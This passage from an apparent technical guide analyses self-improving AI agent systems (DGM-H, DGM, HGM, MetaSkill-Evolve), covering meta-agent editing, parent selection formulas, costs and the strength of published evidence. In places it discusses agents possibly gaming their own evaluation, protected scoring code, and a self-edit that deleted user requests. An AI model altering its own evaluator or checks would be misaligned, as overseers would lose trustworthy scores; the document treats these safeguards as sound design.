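3. Did the edited version produce later versions? For each child, find out which meta agent wrote it. An edit has no effect on later versions if the version that contains it never becomes a parent, or if it adds a function that nothing calls.

*Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of self-improving robots, uses similar criteria. It does not count repeated refitting of a robot's reward model under a fixed training procedure as a change to the improvement procedure. It does count a new update rule or selection criterion, provided the robot keeps it for later rounds.

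Readers can answer all three questions if the run stores each child with a copy of the meta agent that produced it. Three positive answers show that the improver changed and that the system used the new one, but a separate experiment is needed to test whether the new improver is better.

### Applying the check to the hyperagent paper

One baseline in *Hyperagents* shows why the check is useful. Zhang and colleagues froze the DGM-H's meta agent, so the initial agent $g_0$ made every edit, as in the DGM variant with a fixed editor.

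They write that the baseline's procedures for proposing and applying changes "are not themselves modifiable", and that it replicates ADAS's approach. Yet their table comparing the methods gives this baseline a tick for "metacognitive self-modification" and a cross for "self-improving meta agents", and gives the original DGM the reverse.

The frozen baseline fails the check because its improvement procedure is $g_0$, which no edit can change. Each child contains its own copy of the meta agent, which $g_0$ can edit like any other file, but that copy never runs. Someone who inspected only the children's files could find a heavily edited meta agent and wrongly conclude that the improvement procedure had changed.

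The column heading adds "(i.e., hyperagents)" after the term, so the tick probably means that the program has the structure of a hyperagent, with both agents in one editable codebase. This reading makes the table consistent, but the label then describes how the program is organised, while the paper's definition describes a process.

The DGM does better on the check despite its cross, because its agents edit themselves, apart from the fixed diagnosis step.

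| System | Metacognitive, according to its designers or the *Hyperagents* table | Can edit its improvement procedure | Did edit it | Edited version produced later versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGM-H | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DGM-H with frozen meta agent | Yes | No, only unused copies | No | No |
| DGM | No | Partly, not the diagnosis step | Yes | Yes |
| MARS | Yes | No | No | No |

The most important comparison is between the DGM-H and the frozen baseline, because it shows what an editable improver contributes. The label does not distinguish the two, since both have the tick.

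### Whether the word promises too much

One objection to the term "metacognitive" is that it suggests self-knowledge. The definition requires only that the agent can edit certain files, so a script that changed its own editing code at random would qualify.

Zhang and colleagues can reply that they define the term, and that it had no settled meaning in this field. They have a stronger defence in the framework of Liu and van der Schaar, which treats deciding how to learn as part of metacognition. In 2025, Liu and van der Schaar found few systems, if any, that revised their own way of learning, and an editable meta agent makes such revision possible. But this defence applies only to the control part of metacognition, since the definition still doesn't require the agent to monitor anything. The objection to the word is correct, though it doesn't count against the design, and "editable improver"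 would be a more accurate name.

Zhang and colleagues also make the stronger claim that hyperagents develop "sophisticated metacognitive abilities". This claim needs its own evidence. They cite notes in which a hyperagent diagnosed its own mistakes. In one, it concluded that phrases such as "critical yet fair" had made the paper grader too lenient. A language model can write a plausible diagnosis whether or not the diagnosis guides its next edit. Koch compares this to experiments in which people explained choices they had not made. He recommends measuring separately what a system represents about itself, what it can change, and whether the representation helps cause the change.

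Perturbing the system is one way to test whether an agent's monitoring affects its edits, and *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) proposes a perturbation method for measuring metacognition in agents. In one hyperagent run, the stored notes recorded that a version had accepted 94% of papers, and the meta agent then made the grader stricter. An experimenter could restart from the same point with a false record saying the grader had rejected nearly everything. The meta agent should now make the grader more lenient if it uses its monitoring, but if it makes the same edit as before, the notes are not guiding it.

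### Whether anything is fully self-referential

Another objection is that calling a system self-referential is misleading because no system can modify every part of itself. Zhang and colleagues concede the point, but reply that the DGM-H allows much more of the system to change. That is a good answer to the claim that the DGM-H is no different from a fixed-procedure loop, but it does not justify their statement that the DGM-H "is not constrained by its initial implementation", because the initial evaluator constrains every version.

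Koch gives a more basic reason why something must stay fixed. A system choosing between two versions needs a criterion that does not change while it is choosing. If the system replaces that criterion, either the old one approved the replacement or some other criterion did. The criterion can change between rounds, so no particular part has to stay fixed forever. Koch finds no uncontroversial example of an artificial system that revises its own evaluation criterion. In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues let hyperagents rewrite the rule for choosing parents, but the task scoring behind the rule stayed fixed.

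Claims of self-modification also depend on what counts as the system. If the system includes the researchers, even ADAS modifies its improver whenever they update its code. Koch argues that widening the boundary describes a different system and does not make the original program any more self-modifying. Anyone who calls an agent self-referential should therefore specify what the agent includes, such as all the code in its repository but not the model or the evaluator.

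Full self-reference may not be desirable either. Liu and van der Schaar reject complete autonomy because an agent that sets its own goals may get stuck in unproductive loops or drift away from what people want. They suggest several ways to share control, including one where people set the objectives and constraints and the agent manages its own learning. The DGM-H comes close to this arrangement because its evaluator is fixed and its meta agent is editable.

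## Writing the first program and running one modification

The DGM-H starts from a single hyperagent, a small Python codebase with the task agent in one file and the meta agent in another. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues kept this program simple so that their own design ideas would not limit the improvements later versions could try. An outer loop, which the hyperagent cannot edit, runs the modifications and scores the results.

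### The first task agent and meta agent

The first task agent makes one model call per task. Its prompt contains the task's input and a request for a JSON reply with one field named "response", which a few lines of code then extract. The prompt is the same for every domain, so it doesn't specify what the field should contain, which is why the first paper grader failed on format.

The first meta agent's entire prompt is "Modify any part of the codebase at", followed by the code's location. The meta agent has a shell tool, which runs commands without internet access, and a file editor. The editor can show selected lines, create a file, replace one exact piece of text and undo its last edit. The DGM started with less and had to discover line viewing and text replacement during its run.

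According to Zhang and colleagues, the meta agent also receives the location of past results and the number of iterations left. The released code, which the documentation page *meta agent* reproduces, passes both to the meta agent's function but leaves them out of the prompt. The model therefore has to come across the results while using the shell or learn about them from the function's source code.

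Later versions began using this information. One added a routine that reads up to ten past result files and inserts a success rate into the prompt, and another planned around the number of iterations left. The prompt did not request these additions, but people had written the function's inputs and a comment explaining each one, so any model that read the file had a description of what was available. The memory that some versions built for themselves is better evidence of unprompted invention, because nothing in the first program suggested it.

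### One iteration

The pseudocode in *Hyperagents* is short. In plainer notation, it reads:

```
score the first agent and put it in the archive
for each iteration:
    choose parents from the archive
    for each parent p:
        c = p.modify(p, archive)
        s = evaluate(c)
        if c is valid: add (c, s) to the archive
```

The released code adds several steps around the call to `modify`:

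1. The loop starts a clean container, an isolated environment with its own files, and rebuilds the parent inside it. The archive stores each version as a diff, a record of the lines that changed. The loop therefore replays the diffs of the whole lineage in order, as Commonplace, an independent software project, explains in a review of the released code.
2. The parent's meta agent runs in the container. The first version stops after at most 40 tool calls. A single shell command may take two minutes, and the container shuts down after six hours.
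3. The loop undoes any edits to the folder that holds the evaluation code and saves the remaining changes as the child's diff. If no changes remain, it skips the evaluation.
4. The loop checks that Python can load both agents. A child that fails this check gets no valid score.
5. The child attempts a small sample of the training tasks. A paper grader has to get at least one of 10 papers right before it sees all 100, and a coding agent has to solve more than four of 10 problems. Tasks that the loop skips count as failures.
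6. A valid child joins the archive with its score.

The loading check catches a syntax error in the meta agent's code, but not a meta agent that loads and then makes no edits. The DGM's rule was stricter because it discarded children that could no longer edit code. A builder could restore some of that protection with little extra work by requiring each child to make one small, specified edit before it joins the archive.

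A run can cover several domains at once. Zhang and colleagues combined paper review with the design of reward functions, which are code that scores a walking robot's movements during training. The meta agent sees the results from both domains and decides which to work on. Parent selection uses the average score across the two. If a child fails the small sample in one domain, it skips the full evaluation in both, so an edit that greatly improves the paper grader gets almost no credit if it also breaks the robotics code.

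The edit history of the best paper-grading agent shows what single modifications look like. The first published edit to its task agent added generic advice to reason in steps, a field for the reasoning and more error handling. The next edit added a branch of code, used only for papers, that told the model to answer "accept" or "reject", an instruction it had lacked until then. Later edits gave the grader a stricter persona, then replaced the persona with a two-stage procedure that lists weaknesses before deciding, and finally set out criteria for acceptance and rejection.

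### Which program does the modifying

One line of the pseudocode determines whether the system is a hyperagent, a fixed-procedure loop or the original DGM. Let $p$ be the parent, $c$ the child, $g_0$ the first agent and $A$ the archive. In the DGM-H, the parent modifies itself:

$$c = p.\mathrm{modify}(p,\ A)$$

In the version with a fixed meta agent, the first agent modifies every parent:

$$c = g_0.\mathrm{modify}(p,\ A)$$

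In the DGM, a handwritten step first produces an instruction $i$, which the parent then carries out on itself:

$$i = \mathrm{InstrGen}(p), \qquad c = p.\mathrm{modify}(p,\ i)$$

Someone inspecting an unfamiliar system should look first for the program to the left of the dot, then for anything inside the brackets that people wrote. The DGM-H and the fixed version differ by a single variable, so a small coding mistake could turn one into the other without raising an error.

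The DGM's parent gets a specific assignment based on one failed task, whereas a hyperagent gets access to the whole archive and has to work out for itself what went wrong. This is harder, but it doesn't depend on people anticipating the kinds of failure.

The DGM's handwritten diagnosis prompt is specific to coding, so it does not fit paper review, where a separate task agent does the grading and the coding agent only edits that agent. Zhang and colleagues therefore also built DGM-custom, with a rewritten prompt. The new prompt includes the code of both agents, a description of the task, a score report and a log, and the resulting plan may concern either agent.

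DGM-custom is a serious alternative to the DGM-H for a builder with only one domain. The DGM-H had higher median test scores in paper review and robotics, but the differences were not statistically significant. The DGM-H's advantage is that nobody has to write a new diagnosis prompt for each domain.

### What the agent may edit and what stays fixed

The DGM-H can edit the prompts of both agents, the code that parses replies, the tools, memory, logs, error handling and control flow. A version may also change how many model calls it makes and in what order, within the time limit for one iteration. The language model, the evaluator, the task data and the number of iterations stay fixed. The rule for choosing parents is also fixed, except in one side experiment.

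Zhang and colleagues say they fixed these parts for safety, to prevent an agent from gaming its evaluation, and to keep runs comparable. If an agent could switch to a stronger model, for example, nobody could tell how much of a gain came from its edits. They add that fixing the parent-selection rule isolates the effect of changes to the hyperagent.

Much of what Liu and colleagues call the "Improver" is therefore not editable. The DGM-H can rewrite how it proposes changes and writes them into files, but the outer loop evaluates and selects versions, saves each diff and replays it in later iterations.

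Under the first prompt, the meta agent may modify any part of the codebase, but the loop silently reverts edits to the evaluation folder. If the agent edits only that folder, the diff is empty and the iteration is wasted. Naming the protected folder in the prompt would avoid this, but would make the instruction slightly less open.

### The claim about "any computable task"

Zhang and colleagues write that the DGM-H can potentially improve itself for "any computable task", meaning any task that some program could perform with enough time and memory. They base this on Python being Turing-complete, which means it can express any program a computer could run. A hyperagent can rewrite all of its own Python code, so it could in principle become any of those programs.

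The argument is correct about what the agent can express, but it does not show that the search will find the right program. A script that typed random characters into a Python file would also eventually produce every possible program. The DGM-H gets at most a few hundred attempts, and each depends on what a particular language model generates. The version with a fixed meta agent can also write any Python into its task agents, yet its median score in paper review stayed at zero, so the range of task agents that the two systems can express does not explain the difference between them.

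In the side experiment with parent selection, for example, Zhang and colleagues started with random selection and let the agents rewrite the rule. The agents in every run could have written the handwritten rule from the other experiments, which takes only a few lines of Python. They replaced random selection with well-known formulas but didn't consistently find a strong rule, and their median result was lower than with the handwritten one. The difference was within the range of chance, so the experiment shows only that the agents didn't reliably write a good rule even though they could, not that the learned rules were worse.

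A task also needs an evaluator. According to the Commonplace review, the released code supports a fixed list of domains, each with its own handwritten code for loading data, formatting inputs and calculating scores. Someone has to write this code before a hyperagent can start on a new domain. For some computable tasks, nobody has a trustworthy score that is easy to calculate. For others, the score stays at zero until the whole solution works, so it doesn't distinguish a promising child from a useless one.

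The claim holds up better if it means only that the DGM-H, unlike the DGM, does not need the scored task to resemble the work of editing an agent. Its results outside coding support this reading. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that their results come from a finite set of benchmarks and do not establish unbounded improvement, and that progress levelled off within a few hundred iterations.

### What a run costs

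Zhang and colleagues estimate costs in tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. For a run on paper review and robotics, 100 modifications use about 33 million tokens. Evaluating one version uses 0.5 million tokens for the papers and 0.006 million for the robotics task. The total for 100 iterations is

$$33\text{M} + 100 \times 0.506\text{M} = 83.6\text{M tokens.}$$

Evaluation accounts for about 60% of this total, so halving the tokens it uses would reduce the total more than halving the meta agent's tokens. The share varies by domain. Evaluating a coding agent on 60 Polyglot problems takes 0.89 million tokens, while grading 100 solutions to olympiad mathematics problems takes 0.11 million.

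A builder should treat the 83.6 million as a rough guide, for several reasons:

- It assumes that every child completes the full evaluation. Children that fail the small sample cost much less.
- It allows for 100 papers per version, but the training and validation sets contain 100 papers each. Scoring every version on both would add up to 50 million tokens.
- Later versions may make more model calls than the first one, so an iteration is not a fixed amount of computing. Zhang and colleagues note that they compared methods by iterations and not by matched cost.
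- Tokens do not cover the simulations that train the robot.

Prices also differ between models. In this run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the modifications and designed the reward functions, while the older GPT-4o graded the papers. The task agent makes most of the calls, so using a cheaper model for it and a strong one for modification is a sensible way to save money. Zhang and colleagues ran each method five times, which multiplies the cost and at this rate comes to about 418 million tokens per method.

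### A bare or a rich first program

Starting with a minimal program constrains the search less, but the agent spends early iterations on problems that an engineer could have fixed in minutes. Xu (2026), in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, tested this with a 49-line first program containing a short prompt, a shell tool and a loop that called the model until it stopped requesting tools. In each of five rounds, an agent attempted 60 tasks from five benchmarks, then read the complete records of its attempts and rewrote its own code. The same model used the same code to solve tasks and make edits, so each edit also changed how the agent made the next one.

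All four models in the experiment made similar additions within two rounds. These cut off very long command outputs, set time limits for commands and shortened the conversation history when it grew too long. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest gain was on a search benchmark that had not been used to improve the agent, where the score rose from 34 to 90. The first program had crashed on 65 of its tasks because a command printed more text than the model could accept. On four other such benchmarks, the average gain was 1.6 points, which could be chance.

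A large gain over a bare program may therefore mostly show how much the program lacked. Xu's comparison with Codex and Claude Code, coding agents built by professional engineers, is more informative than the gain alone. On unseen tasks from the five training benchmarks, the two stronger models gained about five points over the first program and ended roughly level with those agents. More than half of GLM-5.3's gain came from tasks that it had previously completed with a wrong answer, so in at least one case the improvement went beyond preventing crashes.

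For mathematics grading, Zhang and colleagues started the DGM-H with an existing handmade grader as its task agent and with a meta agent from an earlier run. After 200 iterations, the best version scored 0.700, compared with 0.670 for the handmade grader. A run that started from the bare program reached 0.610 after the same number of iterations, still below the handmade grader's score.

Someone who wants a good grader would naturally start with the best existing one. A researcher who wants to study the improver has more reason to start with a simple program, as long as it can return a valid answer. Supplying the answer format, output limits and time limits prevents failures that are weak evidence of a meta agent's quality. The task agent and meta agent can also start at different levels, with a strong task agent and a simple meta agent.

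### Editing all the code or only part of it

A model that can edit everything can also do lasting damage. In Xu's experiment, the weaker GPT-5.6 Luna added code that deleted older parts of a long conversation, including the user's requests. Its runs became longer because the model no longer had information it needed. GPT-5.6 Luna mistook the longer runs for pointless repetition and cut the retained history further, from 480,000 characters to 48,000 over the next three rounds. Its final program scored 9.2 points below the 49-line original.

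Xu's loop accepted any version that ran and kept only the latest one. An archive would have kept the original available as a parent for later versions, but it would not have corrected the misdiagnosis. Xu also limited how many lines each round could add, starting at 500 and falling to 100, because early runs without a limit had accumulated rules specific to individual tasks. Such a limit constrains the size of an edit but still allows changes to any part of the code.

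Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *MetaSkill-Evolve*, restrict editing much more. Their agent can rewrite only instruction files in Markdown, a simple text format. Every version has a *task skill*, which contains instructions for the task, and a *meta-skill*, which consists of five files that guide five agents:

- The Analyzer diagnoses the worst failure.
- The Retriever finds relevant earlier attempts.
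- The Allocator decides how many children to make.
- The Proposer drafts the edit.
- The Evolver writes it into the files.

The task skill changes in every round, but the meta-skill changes only once every $H$ rounds, with $H = 2$ as the default. Wang and colleagues chose the slower schedule because each round works from a single failed example, which is a noisy basis for judging an improvement procedure. Before revising the meta-skill, the system averages the recent gains:

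$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \Delta U_j$$

Here $n$ is the number of recent children and $\Delta U_j$ is the difference in validation score between child $j$ and its parent. The system presents this average, along with the recent diagnoses and outcomes, as a failed task. The same five agents then work on that task and rewrite all five of their own files together, so that if the new Proposer file relies on new failure categories, the new Analyzer file produces them.

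This design makes part of the improvement procedure editable at little risk, since a bad instruction cannot stop the program from loading. The five roles and their running order stay fixed, so the agents could learn to diagnose failures better, but they could not add a sixth agent that tests a proposal before the Evolver applies it. *You Live More Than Once* (2026) describes another text-based system, which revises both its task skills and the procedure for maintaining them.

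The evidence that revising the meta-skill helps is weaker than it first appears. On OfficeQA, a question-answering benchmark, the full system answered 55.3% of the test questions correctly, while a baseline that revised only the task skill answered 48.9%. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to the meta-skill, which they describe as the only difference between the two. But the baseline also made just one child per round and could not share attempts between branches. In a separate test, the full system ran for six rounds instead of five, with three meta-skill revisions instead of two, and scored 48.9%, the same as the baseline. Either the extra round and revision lowered the score, or scores vary between runs by as much as the claimed effect.

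Wang and colleagues also did not directly test their reason for the slower schedule. They tried revising the meta-skill every two, four and eight rounds, and every two rounds worked best on all three benchmarks. They did not try revising it every round, the schedule they warn against because of noise.

*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research agent for problems whose answers a program or data can check. Its program is divided by purpose into a protected *kernel* and an editable *genome*. The agent may change whatever it has a legitimate reason to change, except anything that would let it alter its own score. The kernel therefore holds the scoring code, hidden data, archive, budget and acceptance rules. The genome holds the prompts, tools, skills and a playbook of lessons, each linked to the runs that support it. It also includes the files for the meta agent's own prompt and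 procedure, and the script the meta agent uses to look for weaknesses.

The meta agent proposes one edit at a time, affecting at most 12 files. It must also state its evidence, the cause of the problem and which tasks it expects the edit to fix. The kernel then compares that prediction with the results. The DGM-H doesn't require this, so an observer has to infer each edit's purpose from the code and logs.

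The Infinity Machine is more useful as an example of a clear boundary than as evidence that self-editing works. In six days it produced four results beyond the published state of the art in quantum information. These came from work on 14 problems that cost about $180 in model usage. But it tried only once to adopt a playbook it had written for itself, and the kernel rejected the change because of its cost. Ganesan reports that the operator's manual changes were decisive for several results.

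Those changes included new search strategies for mathematics, machine learning and astronomy. The system's rules placed these strategies in the kernel, so the agent could not have made the changes itself. A builder can learn from such cases by logging every manual change during the first runs. If people keep rewriting a component that does not affect scoring, the agent should probably be allowed to edit it.

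## Choosing which versions to keep and modify

The rules for choosing parents and admitting children to the archive stay fixed in the DGM-H's main experiments. Each new version starts from its parent's code, so these rules determine which edits later versions inherit.

### Why the archive keeps weak versions

The DGM-H archives every child whose code loads, even if it scores worse than its parent. A loop that kept only the best version so far would get stuck whenever an improvement takes two edits and the first one lowers the score. Suppose the meta agent splits the paper grader's single prompt into two stages, one that lists weaknesses and one that decides. If the second stage can't yet read the first stage's output, the score falls and the simpler loop discards the two-stage design. An archive keeps it, so a later round can fix the bug.

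In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang and colleagues report that the DGM's best SWE-bench agent descended from two versions, at iterations 4 and 56, that scored lower than their parents. The archive also let the search try the same feature more than once. Finer-grained file editing, for example, can be written in many ways that lead to very different scores.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a greedy DGM, which always modified the best agent. It reached 39.7% on SWE-bench and 30.0% on the 50-task Polyglot subset, while the DGM reached 50.0% and 38.0%. A version that always modified the newest working agent did even worse. These gaps suggest that sometimes modifying weaker agents helps, but the paper gives only one score per benchmark for the greedy version, so part of the difference may be due to chance.

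Keeping every version takes little storage or compute, because each one is stored as a short diff and needs no further tests. The results of every version also remain available to later meta agents.

### Testing on a small sample first

Testing a new version costs far more than storing it, which is why the DGM-H starts with a small sample of the training tasks. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues set these requirements:

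| Domain | First stage | Needed to continue | All training tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 10 tasks | More than 4 solved | 60 tasks |
| Paper review | 10 papers | At least 1 correct | 100 papers |
| Robotics | 3 attempts at one task | At least 1 non-zero score | 6 attempts |
| Mathematics grading | 10 solutions | At least 1 correct | 100 solutions |

The published estimate is 0.5 million tokens for 100 papers, so the first ten use about 0.05 million. If half the children failed the first stage, the average would fall by 45%, to 0.275 million tokens per child.

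A paper grader that guessed at random would get at least one of ten papers right 99.9% of the time, so the grader threshold mostly filters out programs that return no valid answer. The coding threshold, five of ten tasks, is much stricter. The DGM-H's best coding agents solved a median of 34% of the 50 further training tasks. If the first ten tasks were a random sample, an agent with that success rate would solve fewer than five of them about 77% of the time. But every version gets the same ten tasks, so passing depends heavily on how hard those tasks are.

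A child that fails the first stage can still join the archive, but the tasks it skipped count as failures. A coding agent that solves four of the first ten tasks therefore scores 4 out of 60, or 0.07, no matter how well it might have done on the other 50. With such a low score, it will rarely become a parent.

The DGM added a third evaluation stage on SWE-bench. An agent that solved over 40% of the first 60 tasks and ranked in the archive's top two was tested on more tasks, for a total of 200. This gives the most testing to the agents whose exact ranking matters most.

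### The parent-selection formula

The DGM-H chooses parents at random, but not with equal probability. Let $s_i$ be the validation score of agent $i$ (or its training score, in a domain without validation tasks), $n_i$ the number of its children that loaded successfully, and $m$ the mean score of the three best agents in the archive. Each agent receives a weight:

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(s_i - m)}} \times \frac{1}{1 + n_i}$$

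The first factor is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. It equals 0.5 for an agent that scores exactly $m$. The number 10 sets the sharpness of the curve, so an agent 0.1 above $m$ gets 0.73 and an agent 0.1 below gets 0.27. The second factor favours agents that the loop has rarely used, because it falls from 1 to 1/2 after the first working child and to 1/3 after the second. Dividing each weight by the total turns the weights into probabilities:

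$$p_i = \frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Suppose, for simplicity, that the loop is choosing among only four agents, whose three best scores average 0.55.

| Agent | Score | Working children | Sigmoid factor | Children factor | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 4 | 0.622 | 0.200 | 0.124 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.55 | 0 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.59 |
| C | 0.50 | 1 | 0.378 | 0.500 | 0.189 | 0.22 |
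| D | 0.20 | 0 | 0.029 | 1.000 | 0.029 | 0.03 |

Agent A has the best score but only a 15% chance of becoming the next parent, because it already has four working children. Agent B scores nearly as high and has none, so the loop chooses it about four times as often. Agent D has a small chance, and no agent's probability falls to zero.

The DGM used the same formula with a fixed midpoint of 0.5 in place of $m$. The change makes little difference in this example, since 0.55 is close to 0.5, but it matters when scores are much higher or lower. With the fixed midpoint, an agent that scores 0.90 gets a sigmoid factor only 1.03 times that of an agent at 0.80, so the rule barely distinguishes strong agents. An agent at 0.20, however, gets 2.6 times the factor of an agent at 0.10. With the moving midpoint, these ratios no longer depend on whether scores are high or low overall. If the top three agents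 score 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70, the best gets 1.46 times the factor of the second, and the ratio is the same for 0.20, 0.10 and 0.00. That suits a system meant for domains with very different typical scores. The DGM also excluded agents with perfect scores, which would have had no failed task to diagnose, while the DGM-H lets any archived agent become a parent.

No term in the DGM-H's selection formula measures how well an agent's descendants score, although Zhang and colleagues write that the rule favours agents that "generate strong descendants". The children factor can even favour an agent that edits badly. If agent B's meta agent produced only children that failed to load, $n_i$ would stay at zero and B would keep its full weight. The other agents would lose weight with each working child, so the loop would choose B more and more often. Counting failed attempts too would fix this, but it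 would also penalise an agent for a few unlucky failures.

### Why a high scorer can be a poor ancestor

A high score doesn't always mean the meta agent is good, as the poetry example showed. The score may also be partly luck, which the children won't inherit. And some designs, such as a long prompt full of special cases, do well at first but are hard to extend.

The DGM's logs show that even in coding, an agent's score is a poor guide to its editing skill. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) compared parents' quality with their children's gains in the SWE-bench run, measuring the two on separate halves of the tasks so that a lucky parent would not distort the result. Better parents did not produce larger gains. The estimated slope was −0.15, with a confidence interval from −0.35 to +0.02.

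Choosing high scorers can still make sense, because children inherit most of their parents' code and therefore much of any advantage in score. An agent that scores 0.60 and whose edits add nothing will have better children than an agent that scores 0.20 and whose edits each add a few points. The second agent is the better choice only if the run lasts long enough for its descendants to catch up.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

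The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) chooses parents by how well their descendants do. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025) borrow the biological term *clade* for an ancestor and all its descendants. They want to know the expected score of the best agent in a clade at the end of the run. They prove that, under certain assumptions, knowing this value exactly would be enough to implement a Gödel machine. The assumptions include that only the final agent matters, that tests are repeatable, and that proofs use no resources.

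No system can know this value in advance, so HGM estimates it from the test results so far. For agent $a$ with clade $C(a)$, the estimate is the share of all tests in the clade that ended in success:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{CMP}}(a) = \frac{\sum_{b \in C(a)} \text{passes}(b)}{\sum_{b \in C(a)} \big(\text{passes}(b) + \text{failures}(b)\big)}$$

CMP stands for clade metaproductivity. Suppose one agent passed 6 of its 10 tests and its descendants passed 9 of 30. The first agent's CMP estimate is then 15/40, or 0.375. A second agent passed 5 of 10, but its descendants passed 21 of 30, so its estimate is 26/40, or 0.65. A greedy rule would modify the first agent, whereas HGM favours the second.

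HGM uses Thompson sampling to choose which agent to modify. For each agent, it draws a random number from a distribution centred near the success rate of the agent's clade, and it modifies the agent with the highest draw. The distribution is wide for a clade with few tests, so HGM sometimes picks an agent from a little-tested clade over one whose clade has a higher success rate. HGM narrows the distributions as the budget runs out, which shifts the search from exploring to building on the best lineages.

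HGM also separates testing from modification. The DGM gives each new agent a batch of tests immediately, and Wang and colleagues point out that an agent that has failed nine tasks in a row keeps using up tests. HGM runs one test at a time and can choose any agent for it. It creates a new agent only when $N^{0.6}$ is at least the number of agents, where $N$ is the number of tests so far. A budget of 800 tests therefore allows about 55 agents, compared with only 13 at 60 tests per agent.

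### How good the evidence for HGM is

Wang and colleagues checked how well each method's measure correlated with the best score that an agent's descendants later reached. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and 0 would mean no predictive value.

| Method | What it uses to judge an agent | SWE-bench subset | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | Own score | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| DGM | Own score | 0.29 | 0.38 |
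| HGM | Results of the whole clade | 0.78 | 0.63 |

These figures give more weight to estimates based on more tests. Without that weighting, HGM still led, with 0.51 on SWE-bench and 0.87 on Polyglot. To keep the comparison fair, Wang and colleagues calculated HGM's estimate without the agent's own results or the branch containing the best descendant.

The low correlations for SICA and the DGM support the claim that an agent's own score is a weak guide to how well its descendants will perform. HGM's higher correlations are harder to interpret because HGM predicts the best descendant's score from the scores of its relatives, which share much of its code and will tend to score similarly for that reason alone. A high correlation may therefore reflect coding skill shared across a lineage rather than the ancestor's ability to make improvements. The estimate is also least useful for new agents,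 since an agent without descendants has only its own results.

In the direct comparison, every method had 800 tests and started from the same agent. HGM's final agent solved 56.7% of the 60 SWE-bench tasks and the DGM's solved 53.3%, a difference of two tasks. On Polyglot the scores were 30.5% and 27.1%. These leads are too small to establish that HGM finds better agents. HGM did use much less processor time, 517 hours against 1,231 on SWE-bench and 347 against 2,385 on Polyglot. But it also runs tests and modifications in parallel without waiting for a whole batch to finish, so its choice of parents doesn't explain the whole difference in time.

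A longer run on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks raised the score from 53.2% to 61.4%. The improvement carried over to tasks from a related benchmark that the search had never used, where the final agent scored 40.1% and the initial one 34.8%.

Better edits can also matter more than better selection. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) kept HGM's rule for choosing parents but gave the editor more evidence. The editor could compare an agent's attempts at two tasks, or two lineages' attempts at the same task, instead of reading one failed attempt. With equal numbers of tests and modifications, the new system raised the score on 60 Polyglot tasks from 50.8% to 93.2%, while HGM reached 77.9%. Without the comparisons between lineages, the new system reached 74.6%. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the cost of the experiments limited them to few independent runs. If the result holds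 up, it is another reason to keep weak versions, since the editor can use their logs for comparison.

No experiment in *Hyperagents* uses HGM's rule to choose parents. The case for trying it may be stronger for paper grading than for coding, because an agent that grades papers well is even less likely to be good at editing code than one that does well on coding tasks.

### The DGM-H's growth score

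Zhang and colleagues did use a measure based on descendants after their runs had finished, to decide which hyperagent to carry over to a new domain. They call it the growth score. It averages how much each descendant $j$ improves on agent $i$, and counts distant descendants less:

$$G(i) = \frac{1}{|D(i)|} \sum_{j \in D(i)} (s_j - s_i)\, \gamma^{\,d(i,j)}$$

Here $D(i)$ is the set of descendants of agent $i$, $d(i,j)$ is the number of modifications between agents $i$ and $j$, and $\gamma$ is a discount, which Zhang and colleagues set to 0.6. They considered only agents with at least three descendants to reduce noise.

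Take an agent that scores 0.50, with children at 0.60 and 0.45 and a grandchild at 0.70. The children contribute $0.10 \times 0.6 = 0.060$ and $-0.05 \times 0.6 = -0.030$. The grandchild is two steps away, so it contributes $0.20 \times 0.36 = 0.072$. The growth score is

$$G = \frac{0.060 - 0.030 + 0.072}{3} = 0.034.$$

The discount reflects which agent did the editing. In the DGM-H, an agent's meta agent produces its children, but a child's meta agent, which may contain new edits, produces the grandchild. The original agent is therefore only partly responsible for the grandchild's score. HGM's estimate has no such discount, so a test counts the same at any depth in the lineage.

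Subtracting the agent's own score prevents a strong agent from ranking highly just because its children inherit its strength. But it favors weak agents, whose descendants have more room to improve. Suppose an agent scores 0.0 because of a format error, and its three children fix the error and score 0.50. The agent's growth score is 0.30, almost nine times the score in the example above, even though nearly any meta agent could make that repair. Ranking agents only against others with similar scores would reduce this bias.

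### Letting the agents rewrite the selection rule

In the side experiment, the agents could edit the procedure for selecting parents, which started as random choice. The newest agent in the archive selected the parents in each iteration. Zhang and colleagues compared this setup with purely random selection and with the handwritten formula, running each five times on paper review and robotics together. The initial agent averaged 0.030 on the test tasks.

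| Parent selection | Median test score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Random throughout | 0.428 | 0.407–0.432 |
| Editable, starting from random | 0.491 | 0.387–0.512 |
| Handwritten formula | 0.532 | 0.384–0.586 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. The methods ranked in the order we would expect if better selection helps, but five runs per method are too few to confirm this. Random selection achieved about four-fifths of the gain made with the handwritten formula. Some of that gain comes from repairing the answer format, which hardly depends on choosing the parent well.

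Within a few iterations of every run, the agents replaced random choice with a version of the upper confidence bound (UCB), a standard formula for balancing known good options against little-tried ones. It adds a bonus to each agent's score:

$$\text{UCB}_i = s_i + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln(N + 1)}{n_i + 1}}$$

Here $s_i$ is a rescaled score, $N$ is the total number of children, $n_i$ is the number that agent $i$ has, and $c$ sets the size of the bonus. Other versions chose agents at random, with probabilities that rose with the score, and adjusted how strongly they favoured high scorers during the run. Later rules added bonuses for diversity and for recent agents, and multiplied the total for top performers. Several runs also checked for stagnation and raised $c$ by 40% when the variance of the scores fell below 0.01.

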